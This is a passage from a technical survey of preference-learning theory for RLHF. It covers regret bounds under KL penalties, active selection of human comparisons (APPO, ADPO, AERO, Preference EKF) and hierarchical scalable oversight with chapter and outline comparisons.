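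The first draws both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan's example has three options with utilities 1, 0 and 0. If the first comparison leaves out the good option, the data still allow that the bad ones might be much better than the algorithm's baseline, so it keeps comparing them with each other and learns nothing about the good one. If the algorithm allows utilities from 0 to r, with probability at least 16% it stays at least 0.5 below the best penalised value for e^(r/λ)/2 rounds. With r = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

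The second algorithm always draws one response from the reference model. In the example, the three options have utilities of 0, R and R − 2, and the reference model almost always chooses the worst one. With R = 10, the algorithm can again fail to separate the two good options for about 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees only a 1/64 chance of this and a loss of 0.01 per round, but it confirms that more careful analysis can't remove the exponential factor from the regret bounds of such methods.

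Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The system chooses each new policy because it might be better than the last one, and this comparison tests exactly that. The regret is at most on the order of

κ^λ T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of options, the utility range and log T. Here κ measures how strongly the reference model disfavours responses that people prefer.

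Regret grows as √T when λ = 0 and as T^(2/3) when λ = 1. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The penalty is often weak in practice. Li and Yan note that the best values of λ for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, were about 0.01 and 0.02, which give a rate of almost √T. The theorem covers only a fixed list of options without prompts.

Li and Yan conjecture that the slower rate is unavoidable because, when there is a penalty, removing the exponential dependence must worsen how regret scales with T. They haven't proved this or determined whether their own rate is the best possible.

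### Why greedy sampling can have logarithmic regret

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler algorithm for the penalised objective. In each round, the algorithm estimates utilities from the answers so far and adopts the policy that would be best under the penalty if those estimates were exact. The algorithm adds no bonus for uncertain responses. One response in each comparison comes from this policy and the other from the reference model. Regret grows logarithmically with T.

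The main reason is that the penalised objective is flat at its peak. In the two-style example with λ = 1, a system that overestimates the difference between the styles by 0.1 chooses a slightly wrong mixture and loses about 0.0012. If the error is 0.05, it loses about 0.0003, so halving the error quarters the loss. Without the penalty, the system has to choose a single style, and in the worst case the loss is proportional to the error.

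Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t after t rounds. If each round's loss is proportional to the error, the total loss over T rounds grows as √T, and for T = 10,000 it is about 199 times a constant. If each round's loss is proportional to the squared error, it shrinks as 1/t, so the total grows as log T and is only about 9.8 times a constant after 10,000 rounds.

The errors shrink fast enough only if the system keeps trying all the responses that matter. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof for direct ratings and extend the result to comparisons:

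1. The penalised regret in a round is at most 1/λ times the average squared error in the estimated utilities.
2. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two candidate policies give a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/λ). Any response that matters now therefore had some chance of appearing in every earlier round.
3. The average squared error after t rounds is therefore on the order of e^(2/λ)/t, and adding this up over the rounds gives a logarithm.

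Wu and colleagues' bound also contained the eluder dimension, which can be enormous for neural networks. Wang, Hong and Wang replace it with another factor of log T, so their bound is on the order of

(1/λ) e^(2/λ) log T log(NT/δ).

The exponential factor remains, and it grows from 7.4 when λ = 1 to 485 million when λ = 0.1, which makes the bound useless for 10,000 rounds. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Wu and colleagues' bound. As the penalty vanishes, that bound gives no meaningful guarantee, even though the usual √T rate should return.

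Unlike the exponential factor in the table of slopes, this one comes from a weak penalty, which lets the policy almost stop sampling some responses. Both greedy results fix the utility range at 1, where the logistic curve is never very flat. This is why the algorithm can keep the reference model as its opponent, but the results don't show that it would work with a range of 10.

Simulations fit this account. Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus when λ was 1. Wang, Hong and Wang tested a small problem with direct ratings and values of λ from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling did much better than a method with a bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but worse when the penalty was very weak.

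Wang, Hong and Wang also analyse a method with a bonus for comparisons. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is at most on the order of the smaller of d/λ and √(dT), where d is the eluder dimension. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, this bound has no exponential factor in 1/λ and grows no faster than √T, so if the trade-off Li and Yan conjecture is unavoidable, it must come from wider utility ranges.

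### Which regret each bound measures

A policy can have zero penalised regret and still lose utility in every round. In the two-style example with λ = 1, the best policy under the penalty uses the worse style 45% of the time, so it loses 0.09 utility per round, or 900 over 10,000 rounds. Greedy sampling also draws responses from the reference model, and these lose another 1,000, which the penalised regret excludes.

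*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) scores greedy learning only on the response that the estimated utilities rank highest. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, if the best response leads by a clear margin under every candidate utility function. The same kind of algorithm can therefore have bounded regret when scored on its top-ranked response, logarithmic regret when scored on its policy under the penalty, and regret proportional to T when scored on the utility of the responses it actually writes.

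Logarithmic regret also requires a strong enough penalty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show this for direct ratings of K options in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. Over T rounds, penalised regret grows roughly as (K/λ) log²T when the penalty strength λ is above √(K/T), and roughly as √(KT) when it is below. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about λ = 0.014. They warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

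For ordinary regret, the SI-CDB algorithm from *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a solution. It picks the response that currently looks best, then chooses a challenger that has a high estimated utility and whose distance from the first response is still uncertain. As with AURORA, regret counts both responses, so a weak challenger increases it.

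The main term in SI-CDB's bound depends only polynomially on the utility range. The limit on the number of rounds with large errors still has an exponential factor, but it grows only as log T. This second term becomes small relative to the main term as T grows, but that can take many rounds. If the factor is e¹⁰, the limit at round 10,000 is about 200,000 rounds with large errors, which is more than the number of rounds played.

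| Method | What the guarantee measures | Growth | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | Samples needed for a final policy within ε of the best | 1/ε² | None, but R⁷ |
| Li and Yan | Penalised regret of the current policy | T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)) | None |
| SI-CDB | Utility lost by both responses | Polynomial in T | In R, but only in a term that grows as log T |
| Greedy sampling, without the eluder dimension | Penalised regret of one of the two responses | log²T | e^(2/λ), with R fixed at 1 |

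The logarithmic bound in the last row doesn't make greedy sampling the best of the four. If a historian has to read and use both drafts in every round, the relevant measure is the utility lost by both. If the drafts written during training are thrown away, the quality of the final policy matters more. Penalised regret is the right measure only if staying close to the reference model is worth the utility lost by doing so.

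## Selective human labelling when training language models

The methods for avoiding exponential regret collect a comparison in every round, although many of the answers are predictable. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, applied the width test to this problem. They proved a query bound for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. Their theorem covers noisy comparisons and width-based querying at a single level of evaluation. They also built a version for language models, where utility is a neural network and no one can compute the formal width. This version and later ones replace the width with something easier to compute and lack the theorem's guarantee.

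### A width test for weighted sums

The theoretical algorithm, APPO, assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The system estimates the weights from the answers so far.
2. It draws one response at random as a baseline, then picks the response that could plausibly beat the baseline by the most.
3. It computes the pair's uncertainty, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and gains vvᵀ with every question.
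4. If the uncertainty is at most a threshold Γ, the system uses the pair without asking. Otherwise it redraws the first response from its current policy, asks a person to compare the two and updates the policy.

Suppose the features are accuracy and style, and Σ starts as the identity matrix. A pair that differs by one unit in accuracy alone has an uncertainty of 1 at first and 1/√(1 + n) after n queries about such pairs. With Γ = 0.2, the system stops querying them after 24 queries. A pair that differs by one unit in style alone still has an uncertainty of 1, so the system would query it.

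The uncertainty, multiplied by a confidence factor β that grows as √d, bounds the error in the estimated utility difference. Ji and colleagues choose Γ so that 2βΓ is less than the gap Δ. In a round without a question, the chosen response then falls short of the best by less than Δ, so it must be the best. Regret therefore builds up only in rounds with questions, and there are at most on the order of d/Γ² such rounds. Since Γ is proportional to Δ/√d, this gives about d²/Δ² questions and a regret of about d²/Δ, however long the system runs.

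AURORA's query bound grows as the cube of the number of options, so it is useless for a language model, which can produce astronomically many responses. APPO's bound avoids this problem, but Δ must be known in advance, and APPO's regret counts only the first response. The second response is random in every round, so regret that counted both, as AURORA's does, would grow in proportion to T. Ji and colleagues justify their measure by assuming that users pick the better response.

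### Replacing the width with the predicted gap

The practical version, ADPO, uses direct preference optimisation. DPO needs no separate utility function because it derives one from the language model:

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

A response y to prompt x has high utility if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

In place of the width, ADPO uses the predicted utility gap between the two responses, |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|. If this is below a threshold, the method uses a label from the dataset. Otherwise it labels the pair itself, with the response that the model already favours as the winner. The main experiment set the threshold at 1.5, which corresponds to 82% confidence under the Bradley–Terry model. (The printed rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and the label counts show which way it should go.)

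The predicted gap can be small or large regardless of how much the system has learned. Two equally good responses have a gap near zero however many similar pairs people have compared, so ADPO keeps requesting labels for close calls. When the model is confidently wrong, the gap is large and ADPO doesn't request a label. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't apply directly to ADPO.

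They tested it on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training. The dataset contained about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a stored label. They describe the labels as human, but the dataset is probably a version of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks, as well as the scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

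| Method | Labels used | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.4 | 30.2 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.66 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.12 |
| ADPO without self-assigned labels | 43,000 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 58.50 |

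ADPO slightly outscored DPO with 52% of the labels. But DPO had done almost as well by 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels added little even without careful selection. ADPO's lead also depends on TruthfulQA, since it averages 61.7 on the other five benchmarks, compared with 62.0 for DPO.

When ADPO discarded the confident pairs instead of labelling them itself, its lead disappeared. The gain seems to come more from the self-assigned labels than from the choice of questions. Those labels may also do harm. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO labelled more pairs itself, and the maths score fell well below its level before any preference training.

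### Where the interval lies

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) start from a fixed pool of response pairs and try to identify the better response in each. Even a wide interval for the utility difference is enough to do this if it lies entirely above zero. AURORA stops requesting labels for the same reason.

Their greedy rule is to ask about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference. Take three pairs:

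| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 to 1.50 | None |
| B | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 0.08 |

Selecting by width sends A to the human labeller, although the better response is already clear. Selecting by the smallest predicted gap sends C, and the greedy rule sends B.

Zhao and Jun also give a slower algorithm with a proven label bound. Let z be the difference in features between a pair's two responses, w the true weights and p_z the share of questions about that pair. The information from an average question is H(p) = Σ p_z F′(z·w) zzᵀ. The ideal shares minimise

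max_z √(zᵀH(p)⁻¹z) / |z·w|.

The numerator is proportional to the width of the pair's interval, and the denominator is the true utility difference. To reach the same ratio, a pair with a difference of 0.1 needs an interval a tenth as wide as that of a pair with a difference of 1. G-optimal design, a standard method, uses only a numerator of this kind, so it aims for the same precision on both pairs.

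The algorithm doesn't know w, so it estimates the weights in rounds. After each round it sets aside the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly different from zero, then aims for twice the precision on the rest. If ρ is the square of the smallest achievable maximum, the number of labels is at most on the order of

ρ + d²/α,

ignoring logarithms, where α is the smallest slope over the differences in the pool.

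They also prove that, with the logistic curve, any method that is reliable on all such problems needs at least 8αρ ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The proof, like that of Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound, uses two problems that are hard to tell apart. Here the second is made by changing the weights just enough to reverse the preference in the pair with the largest ratio. The factor 8α is about 1.6 if utility differences go up to 1 but only 0.05 if they go up to 5, so ρ is close to the number of labels actually needed only when the differences are modest.

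The other term, d²/α, can be far larger. For 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about 6.5 million labels at 95% confidence. In a simulation of that size, Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels. Their confidence intervals require that earlier answers don't influence which pairs the system asks about, so the theoretical algorithm repeats all its questions at the end. The greedy rule skips this step, so its intervals have no proven confidence level.

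The greedy rule saves the most labels when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different feature, and the utility difference is ε for one pair and 1 for the others. A width-based rule spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

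Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on stored human comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They used Gemma 2, a small language model, to convert the text to features, and trained only a weighted sum of those features, leaving the model itself unchanged. Labels were added 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other methods. A width-based method started well and then stalled, while a method that asked about the smallest predicted gap started slowly and caught up.

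They also used the learned utilities to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The greedy rule's choices had higher average scores under two larger reward models than those of all five alternatives, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

### Pairs that reveal nothing

A selection rule is limited by the pairs it can select from. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* contains an extreme example. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of accuracy and style, neither weight is negative, and the answers are always right. If one chapter in every pair is better on both features, it wins whatever the weights are. A historian who cares only about accuracy then gives the same answers as one who cares only about style, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however large the dataset.

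A learner that chooses its own pairs can ask the historian to compare an accurate but dull chapter with a lively but careless one. The answer rules out some of the possible weights, and more such questions can narrow them down to any desired precision.

The passive learner still predicts every answer correctly on pairs like those in its data. It has not learned the weights, but this matters only when features trade off against each other. Training a language model for high utility is likely to produce such trade-offs.

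Noisy answers help here too, because win rates show how large utility differences are, even in one-sided pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, passive data suffice to learn the weights if the pairs vary enough in every feature, and the error after n comparisons shrinks as √(d/n).

The theorem for active learners assumes that the learner can construct a pair with any combination of features. A language model can't reliably write responses with specified features, so in practice the learner chooses among the responses the model happens to write.

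### Asking when an ensemble disagrees

AERO, a method from Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, widens the choice by having the language model write 20 new responses to each prompt. It measures uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 small reward models that share one text encoder. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every member of the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. Disagreement is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of votes for response j. It is 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.69 if it splits evenly between two responses and 3.0 if all 20 members pick different ones.
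2. Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, divides a batch of 128 prompts into a high-disagreement and a low-disagreement group.
3. For each high-disagreement prompt, one randomly chosen member picks a response. Its opponent is the response for which the members' estimates of the utility difference vary most. An outside judge compares the two.
4. For each low-disagreement prompt, AERO takes the pair about which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and labels it without the judge.

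AERO also excludes pairs that typical ensemble members individually rate as near-ties, with win probabilities between about 29% and 71%. This avoids ADPO's tendency to request labels for near-ties. All the labels train the language model through DPO, but only the judge's labels train the ensemble.

The judge was Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so the experiments included no people and no random errors. Singhal and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback and compared AERO with three methods. Online DPO sends every pair to the judge, COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses, and SEA uses an ensemble like AERO's but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts need the judge. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, with the number of labels in brackets.

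| Model | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used fewer than half as many labels as Online DPO and did better on all three models. It clearly beat SEA in quality only on Qwen, but it used 30–40% fewer labels than SEA. The gains didn't carry over to Arena-Hard, another benchmark, where the largest model's style-adjusted score was 17.0% before training with AERO and 17.2% after, with overlapping error bars.

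Disagreement seems to identify the right prompts to send to the judge. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts at random, the language model learned less per label in all three paired runs. The size of the share mattered much less. In a single run that sent only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement, the smallest model beat its original version 66.2% of the time with 10,400 labels. AERO reached 63.8–64.6% with about 27,000 labels, so it probably uses more than necessary.

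AERO saves labels but requires more computing. On the smallest model, it took about 160 GPU-hours over three runs, compared with 67 for Online DPO. The extra computing may be worthwhile when the judge is an expert, such as a historian.

### Tracking uncertainty with a filter

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) estimate uncertainty without training an ensemble. Their method, Preference EKF, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over a neural network's weights. It updates the distribution after every answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Each answer moves the centre of the distribution and narrows it in the directions the answer gives information about.

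A distribution over all the network's weights would be too large to store. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on eight comparisons, find the 200 directions in which its weights moved most, and track uncertainty only in those directions.

To choose a question, the system samples 100 networks from the distribution and looks for the pair with the greatest expected information. The expected information is the uncertainty of the networks' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If half of the networks give the first option a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information. If every network predicts 50%, the average is also 50%, but the pair is a near-tie and the answer is expected to provide no information.

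Zhou and Biyik tested Preference EKF on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or a robot hand twirl a pen, but not on language models. The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and about 5–15% of them were wrong. After 60 questions, Preference EKF predicted preferences better than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods. It roughly tied with a fourth method, which took 13 hours compared with 12 minutes for Preference EKF.

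Preference EKF did only slightly better with chosen questions than with random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained much more from choosing questions (p < 0.001). Preference EKF's advantage therefore came mostly from learning more from each answer. It uses its uncertainty estimate to choose the next question but not to decide when to stop, because the number of questions is fixed.

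When the labels came from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

When all the functions in a confidence set agree, they are probably right, because the set rarely excludes the true one. An ensemble is a few functions that fit the data, and the true one may lie outside their range. Preference EKF has a similar limit, since its distribution includes only networks reachable along 200 directions that are fixed after eight comparisons.

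Suppose that in every comparison so far, the longer chapter was also the more accurate one. Utility functions that reward length and those that reward accuracy then fit the answers equally well. A confidence set keeps both kinds, so the system asks a human when it has to choose between a short, accurate chapter and a long, careless one. If all 20 members of an ensemble happen to reward length, they all rank the careless chapter higher. The system then labels it the winner without asking a human and trains the language model to write more like it.

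Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of AERO's own labels against the judge. Only 76.4% were right by the judge's standard, although the ensemble had been most confident about these pairs. If 20 members made independent errors and each was right only 65% of the time, their majority would be right about 91% of the time. The members of AERO's ensemble probably share many of their mistakes, since they share an encoder and learn from the same labels. AERO assigned about 55% of the labels in its main runs on this model, so if the error rate was the same there, about 13% of all the training labels were wrong.

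AERO limits the damage by keeping its own labels out of the ensemble's training, so a wrong label can train the language model towards the wrong preference but can't make the ensemble more confident. ADPO has no such separation because the language model also supplies the utilities. Its loss on a self-labelled pair is −ln F(gap), which falls as the gap grows, so training strengthens whatever preference the model already had. In both methods, a confident mistake goes undetected because no human is asked to label that pair.

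A system could guard against this by sending a random sample of its self-labelled pairs to a person during training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 checks would estimate how often the system's labels agree with the person's to within 7 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any neural network. The person's errors would make this rate harder to interpret. If the historian is right 80% of the time, even perfect self-assigned labels would match only 80% of the historian's answers.

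## Judging parts in place of the whole: comparisons in hierarchical reinforcement learning

The methods so far need someone who can judge the system's output directly, even if they sometimes get it wrong. A historian may not be able to compare two 400-page essays at all. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replace that comparison with judgements of chapters and outlines, and bound the utility this loses. Their theorem for comparisons covers noisy answers and a single split into parts, the simplest form of recursive evaluation, but not width-based querying.

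In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one policy sets goals and other policies carry them out. Amodei and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that this structure might help with oversight.

### What the historian can read

Suppose the essay has 20 chapters of 20 pages each. A high-level policy writes the outline by choosing an argument for each chapter, and low-level policies write the chapters. In general, there are H_h goals with H_l steps each, so the whole output has H_h × H_l steps. Yan and Lipton assume that people give reliable feedback on at most max(H_h, H_l) steps. The historian can therefore judge a 20-page chapter or a 20-entry outline, but not the whole essay. Splitting the output once lets a reader who can judge m steps supervise an output of m² steps.

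A goal function defines what each goal means. Given the essay so far and an instruction such as "add an argument about grain prices", it returns the essay with that argument included. Yan and Lipton assume that this function is known and that every goal is reachable, meaning some low-level policy achieves it with certainty. They argue that people often know what good goals look like, since people already write long essays from outlines.

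Regret is measured against the best hierarchical policy that reaches its goals, so low regret ensures good performance only if the goal function is good. If several goal functions are available, the system can treat each as an arm in a bandit problem and learn which works best.

The reading limit covers only what the system adds, so the reader may still need to know a lot beforehand. In the essay example, the state is everything written so far, so judging chapter 15 could require knowing the previous 280 pages. The limit makes more sense in a maze, the standard example in this field, where the high-level policy picks a door and a low-level policy walks to it. Anyone can judge that walk knowing only where it started.

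### With scores, errors add up

Yan and Lipton first consider the case where each step receives a score between 0 and 1, and the essay's value is the sum over all 400 steps. A chapter can score well and still damage the rest of the essay, for example by failing to establish a claim that the next chapter relies on. The low-level policy therefore receives the chapter's score plus a bonus κ for reaching the goal, where κ is at least 2 × H_h × H_l, or 800 for this essay.

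The size of the bonus explains why errors add. Fix the outline policy, and let sᵢ be the shortfall in chapter i's score and pᵢ the probability that the chapter misses its goal. A miss can cost the rest of the essay at most 400 points, so the essay's expected loss is at most

Σᵢ (sᵢ + 400pᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (sᵢ + 800pᵢ).

The right-hand side is the sum of the chapters' own regrets, including the bonus. If every chapter falls short by 0.5 points and misses its goal 0.1% of the time, the essay loses at most 20 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 18 points out of 400. The extra factor of 2 in the bonus allows for the algorithm's overestimates of what the rest of the essay could earn.

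The algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, repeats three steps:

1. For each sub-task it has tried, it calculates the highest average score that the best policy could plausibly achieve.
2. It plans the outline with the highest total, assuming that every chapter will reach its goal.
3. It writes the chapters, a person scores them, and a separate learning algorithm for each sub-task learns from the scores.

The first step uses the learning algorithm's regret guarantee. If chapters on grain prices have averaged 12 points over 100 attempts, and the guarantee limits total regret to 300, the best policy can't average more than 15. The actual formula also allows for chance and missed goals. The second step assumes success, which keeps the planning stable even though the real results of each goal keep changing as the low-level policies learn.

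Over K essays, total regret is at most on the order of

Σᵢ [Rᵢ(Nᵢ) + H_h H_l √Nᵢ],

ignoring logarithms, where Rᵢ is the regret bound for sub-task i and Nᵢ is the number of times the system has attempted it. With a standard learning algorithm, the total grows as √K. Sub-tasks with the same structure can share what they learn. If the system spreads 2,000 attempts evenly over 20 different sub-tasks, the values of √Nᵢ add up to 200. If all 20 are really the same task, the sum is replaced by √2000, or about 45.

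Yan and Lipton contrast this result with the possibility that errors multiply, which would threaten the induction argument of Leike and colleagues. But their theorem has only two levels, and it adds errors across the chapters of one essay. Suppose the essay's 20 chapters were each split into 20 sections. If every section lost 1% of its points to ordinary faults, the essay would also lose 1%. But if every section had a 0.1% chance of a fault that ruins the whole essay, the chance could be 2% for a chapter and 40% for the essay. Each level of 20 parts multiplies this risk by up to 20.

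The historian also reads as much as before, because Hier-UCB-VI needs a score for every chapter of every essay. One reading of 400 pages becomes 20 readings of 20 pages. The historian does not have to judge the outline, though, because scores on a common scale already show which arguments lead to good chapters.

### Why comparing chapters can't rank the arguments

Comparisons lack that common scale. Suppose the essay has just one chapter, which can make either an economic or a diplomatic argument. The system has two drafts of each, and their utilities follow one of two patterns:

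| Draft | Utility in case 1 | Utility in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, first draft | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Economic, second draft | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Diplomatic, first draft | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Diplomatic, second draft | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The historian compares economic drafts only with each other, and diplomatic drafts only with each other. In both cases, the first economic draft is better by 0.2 and the first diplomatic draft by 0.1, so under the logistic curve they win 55% and 52.5% of the time, respectively. Any given record of answers is therefore as likely in one case as in the other.

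Any rule for choosing an argument from these answers must then choose the economic one with the same probability q in both cases. It loses 0.5q on average in case 1 and 0.5(1 − q) in case 2, so its average loss is at least 0.25 in one of them, however many comparisons are collected. Yan and Lipton prove the result for deterministic rules, which lose 0.5 in one of the cases.

Comparisons always leave one additive constant undetermined. Here they leave one for each sub-task, and the choice between sub-tasks depends on those constants. The same problem can affect reward models for language models. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's utility with a program's.

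One remedy is to compare drafts across sub-tasks. The first economic draft would beat the first diplomatic one 62% of the time in case 2 and 38% of the time in case 1, so a majority vote of about 100 answers would identify the right case with 95% confidence. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives another reason for such comparisons. It proves that comparing responses to different prompts improves expected label quality for a broad class of utility distributions, because such pairs tend to differ more in utility.

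Yan and Lipton's impossibility proof covers only comparisons within a sub-task, but their algorithm, as printed, can choose two chapters from different sub-tasks. If the historian can compare such chapters, chapter comparisons may be enough, and Yan and Lipton recommend skipping the outline questions whenever they are.

### Two questions about an outline

Otherwise, the historian also has to compare outlines. This is harder than it sounds, because an outline's value depends on how well the system writes the chapters. Consider two outlines:

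| Outline | Utility with chapters as the system now writes them | Utility with perfect chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Narrative | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Yan and Lipton study two questions. The current-execution question is how good the essay would be with the chapters as the system now writes them, and the narrative outline does better on it. The idealised question is how good the essay would be if every chapter were done perfectly. The statistical outline does better on this one, but the system would lose 0.3 if it used that outline today.

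The current-execution question gives the right answer for today's system, but to answer it the historian must know how well the system handles each kind of argument. That knowledge goes out of date as the system improves. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistants might supply it, but leave open how. Their algorithm makes the knowledge easier to supply because it finishes training the low-level policies before querying the historian about outlines. The historian can answer the idealised question without knowing anything about the system, by imagining perfect chapters.

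### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Yan and Lipton's algorithm for comparisons, Hier-REGIME, builds on REGIME, a method from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. REGIME assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d known features and separates exploration from questioning:

1. The system explores the environment without any feedback and builds a model of how it works.
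2. Using this model, it predicts the average features of the outputs each policy would produce. It then chooses the two policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered.
3. It updates its record of what is covered and repeats the second step until it has N pairs of policies.
4. It runs each pair once and sends all the resulting pairs of outputs to people for comparison.
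5. It finds the weights that best explain the answers and returns the policy with the highest estimated utility.

REGIME's second step uses the same uncertainty formula as APPO, but only to choose the questions, and it asks a fixed number of them. As in Kong and Yang's method, the choice doesn't depend on the answers, so many people can answer at once. REGIME can also reuse the same questions to learn other people's utilities.

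Ignoring the number of steps and other factors, REGIME needs on the order of d²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where d is the number of features. An earlier method needed a comparison every time it explored, so its number of comparisons also grew with the size of the environment. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 features, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 100 million comparisons for the earlier method and 250,000 for REGIME. Both methods explore about equally often, but REGIME does most of its exploration without human comparisons.

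To reduce the exponential factor contained in 1/α, Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version in which people compare two single actions, assuming the best possible continuation after each. The factor then depends on how much utility one action can lose, which is often far less than the range of total utility. The historian has to imagine that best continuation, much as in the idealised question about outlines.

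The second step of REGIME also searches over all pairs of policies, which can be computationally hard. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses randomised exploration to keep the computation manageable. Its improved algorithm still collects pairs in batches and picks the most informative ones, and the paper gives guarantees for both regret and the final policy.

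Hier-REGIME applies the method twice. It first collects N_l comparisons of chapters, estimates the weights and trains the low-level policies. It then keeps those policies fixed, collects N_h comparisons of outlines and chooses the high-level policy. All sub-tasks share one set of weights, so an answer about an economic chapter can also improve the diplomatic chapters.

### How fast the error shrinks

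The guarantee for Hier-REGIME bounds the final policy's shortfall, not the regret during training. If we ignore constants, logarithms and errors in the model of the environment, we can derive the bound in a few steps.

Imperfect chapters add regret on the order of 1/√N_l, and choosing the wrong outline adds regret on the order of E/√N_h, where E is the error in the estimated weights, measured relative to the system's uncertainty. The factor 1/√N_h appears because the system always queries the most uncertain pair of outlines, so no pair can remain very uncertain after N_h queries.

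If the historian answers the current-execution question, the answers match the chapters that the system actually writes. E then stays roughly constant, and the total shortfall is on the order of

1/√N_l + 1/√N_h.

If the historian answers the idealised question, the answers describe perfect chapters, but the system matches them to the features of its own chapters. This biases the estimate:

1. The system's chapters fall short of perfect ones by on the order of 1/√N_l, so the utility difference behind each answer is off by about that much.
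2. The squares of these biases add up to N_h × 1/N_l over all the answers. This is Yan and Lipton's bias lemma, and it makes the total bias √(N_h/N_l).
3. Their proof bounds E² by the sum of three terms: a constant for ordinary noise, the squared bias N_h/N_l, and a cross term for the interaction of noise and bias. The cross term is √N_h × √(N_h/N_l) = N_h/√N_l.
4. The cross term is larger than the squared bias, so E is on the order of 1 + √N_h/N_l^(1/4).
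5. Dividing by √N_h gives 1/√N_h + 1/N_l^(1/4).

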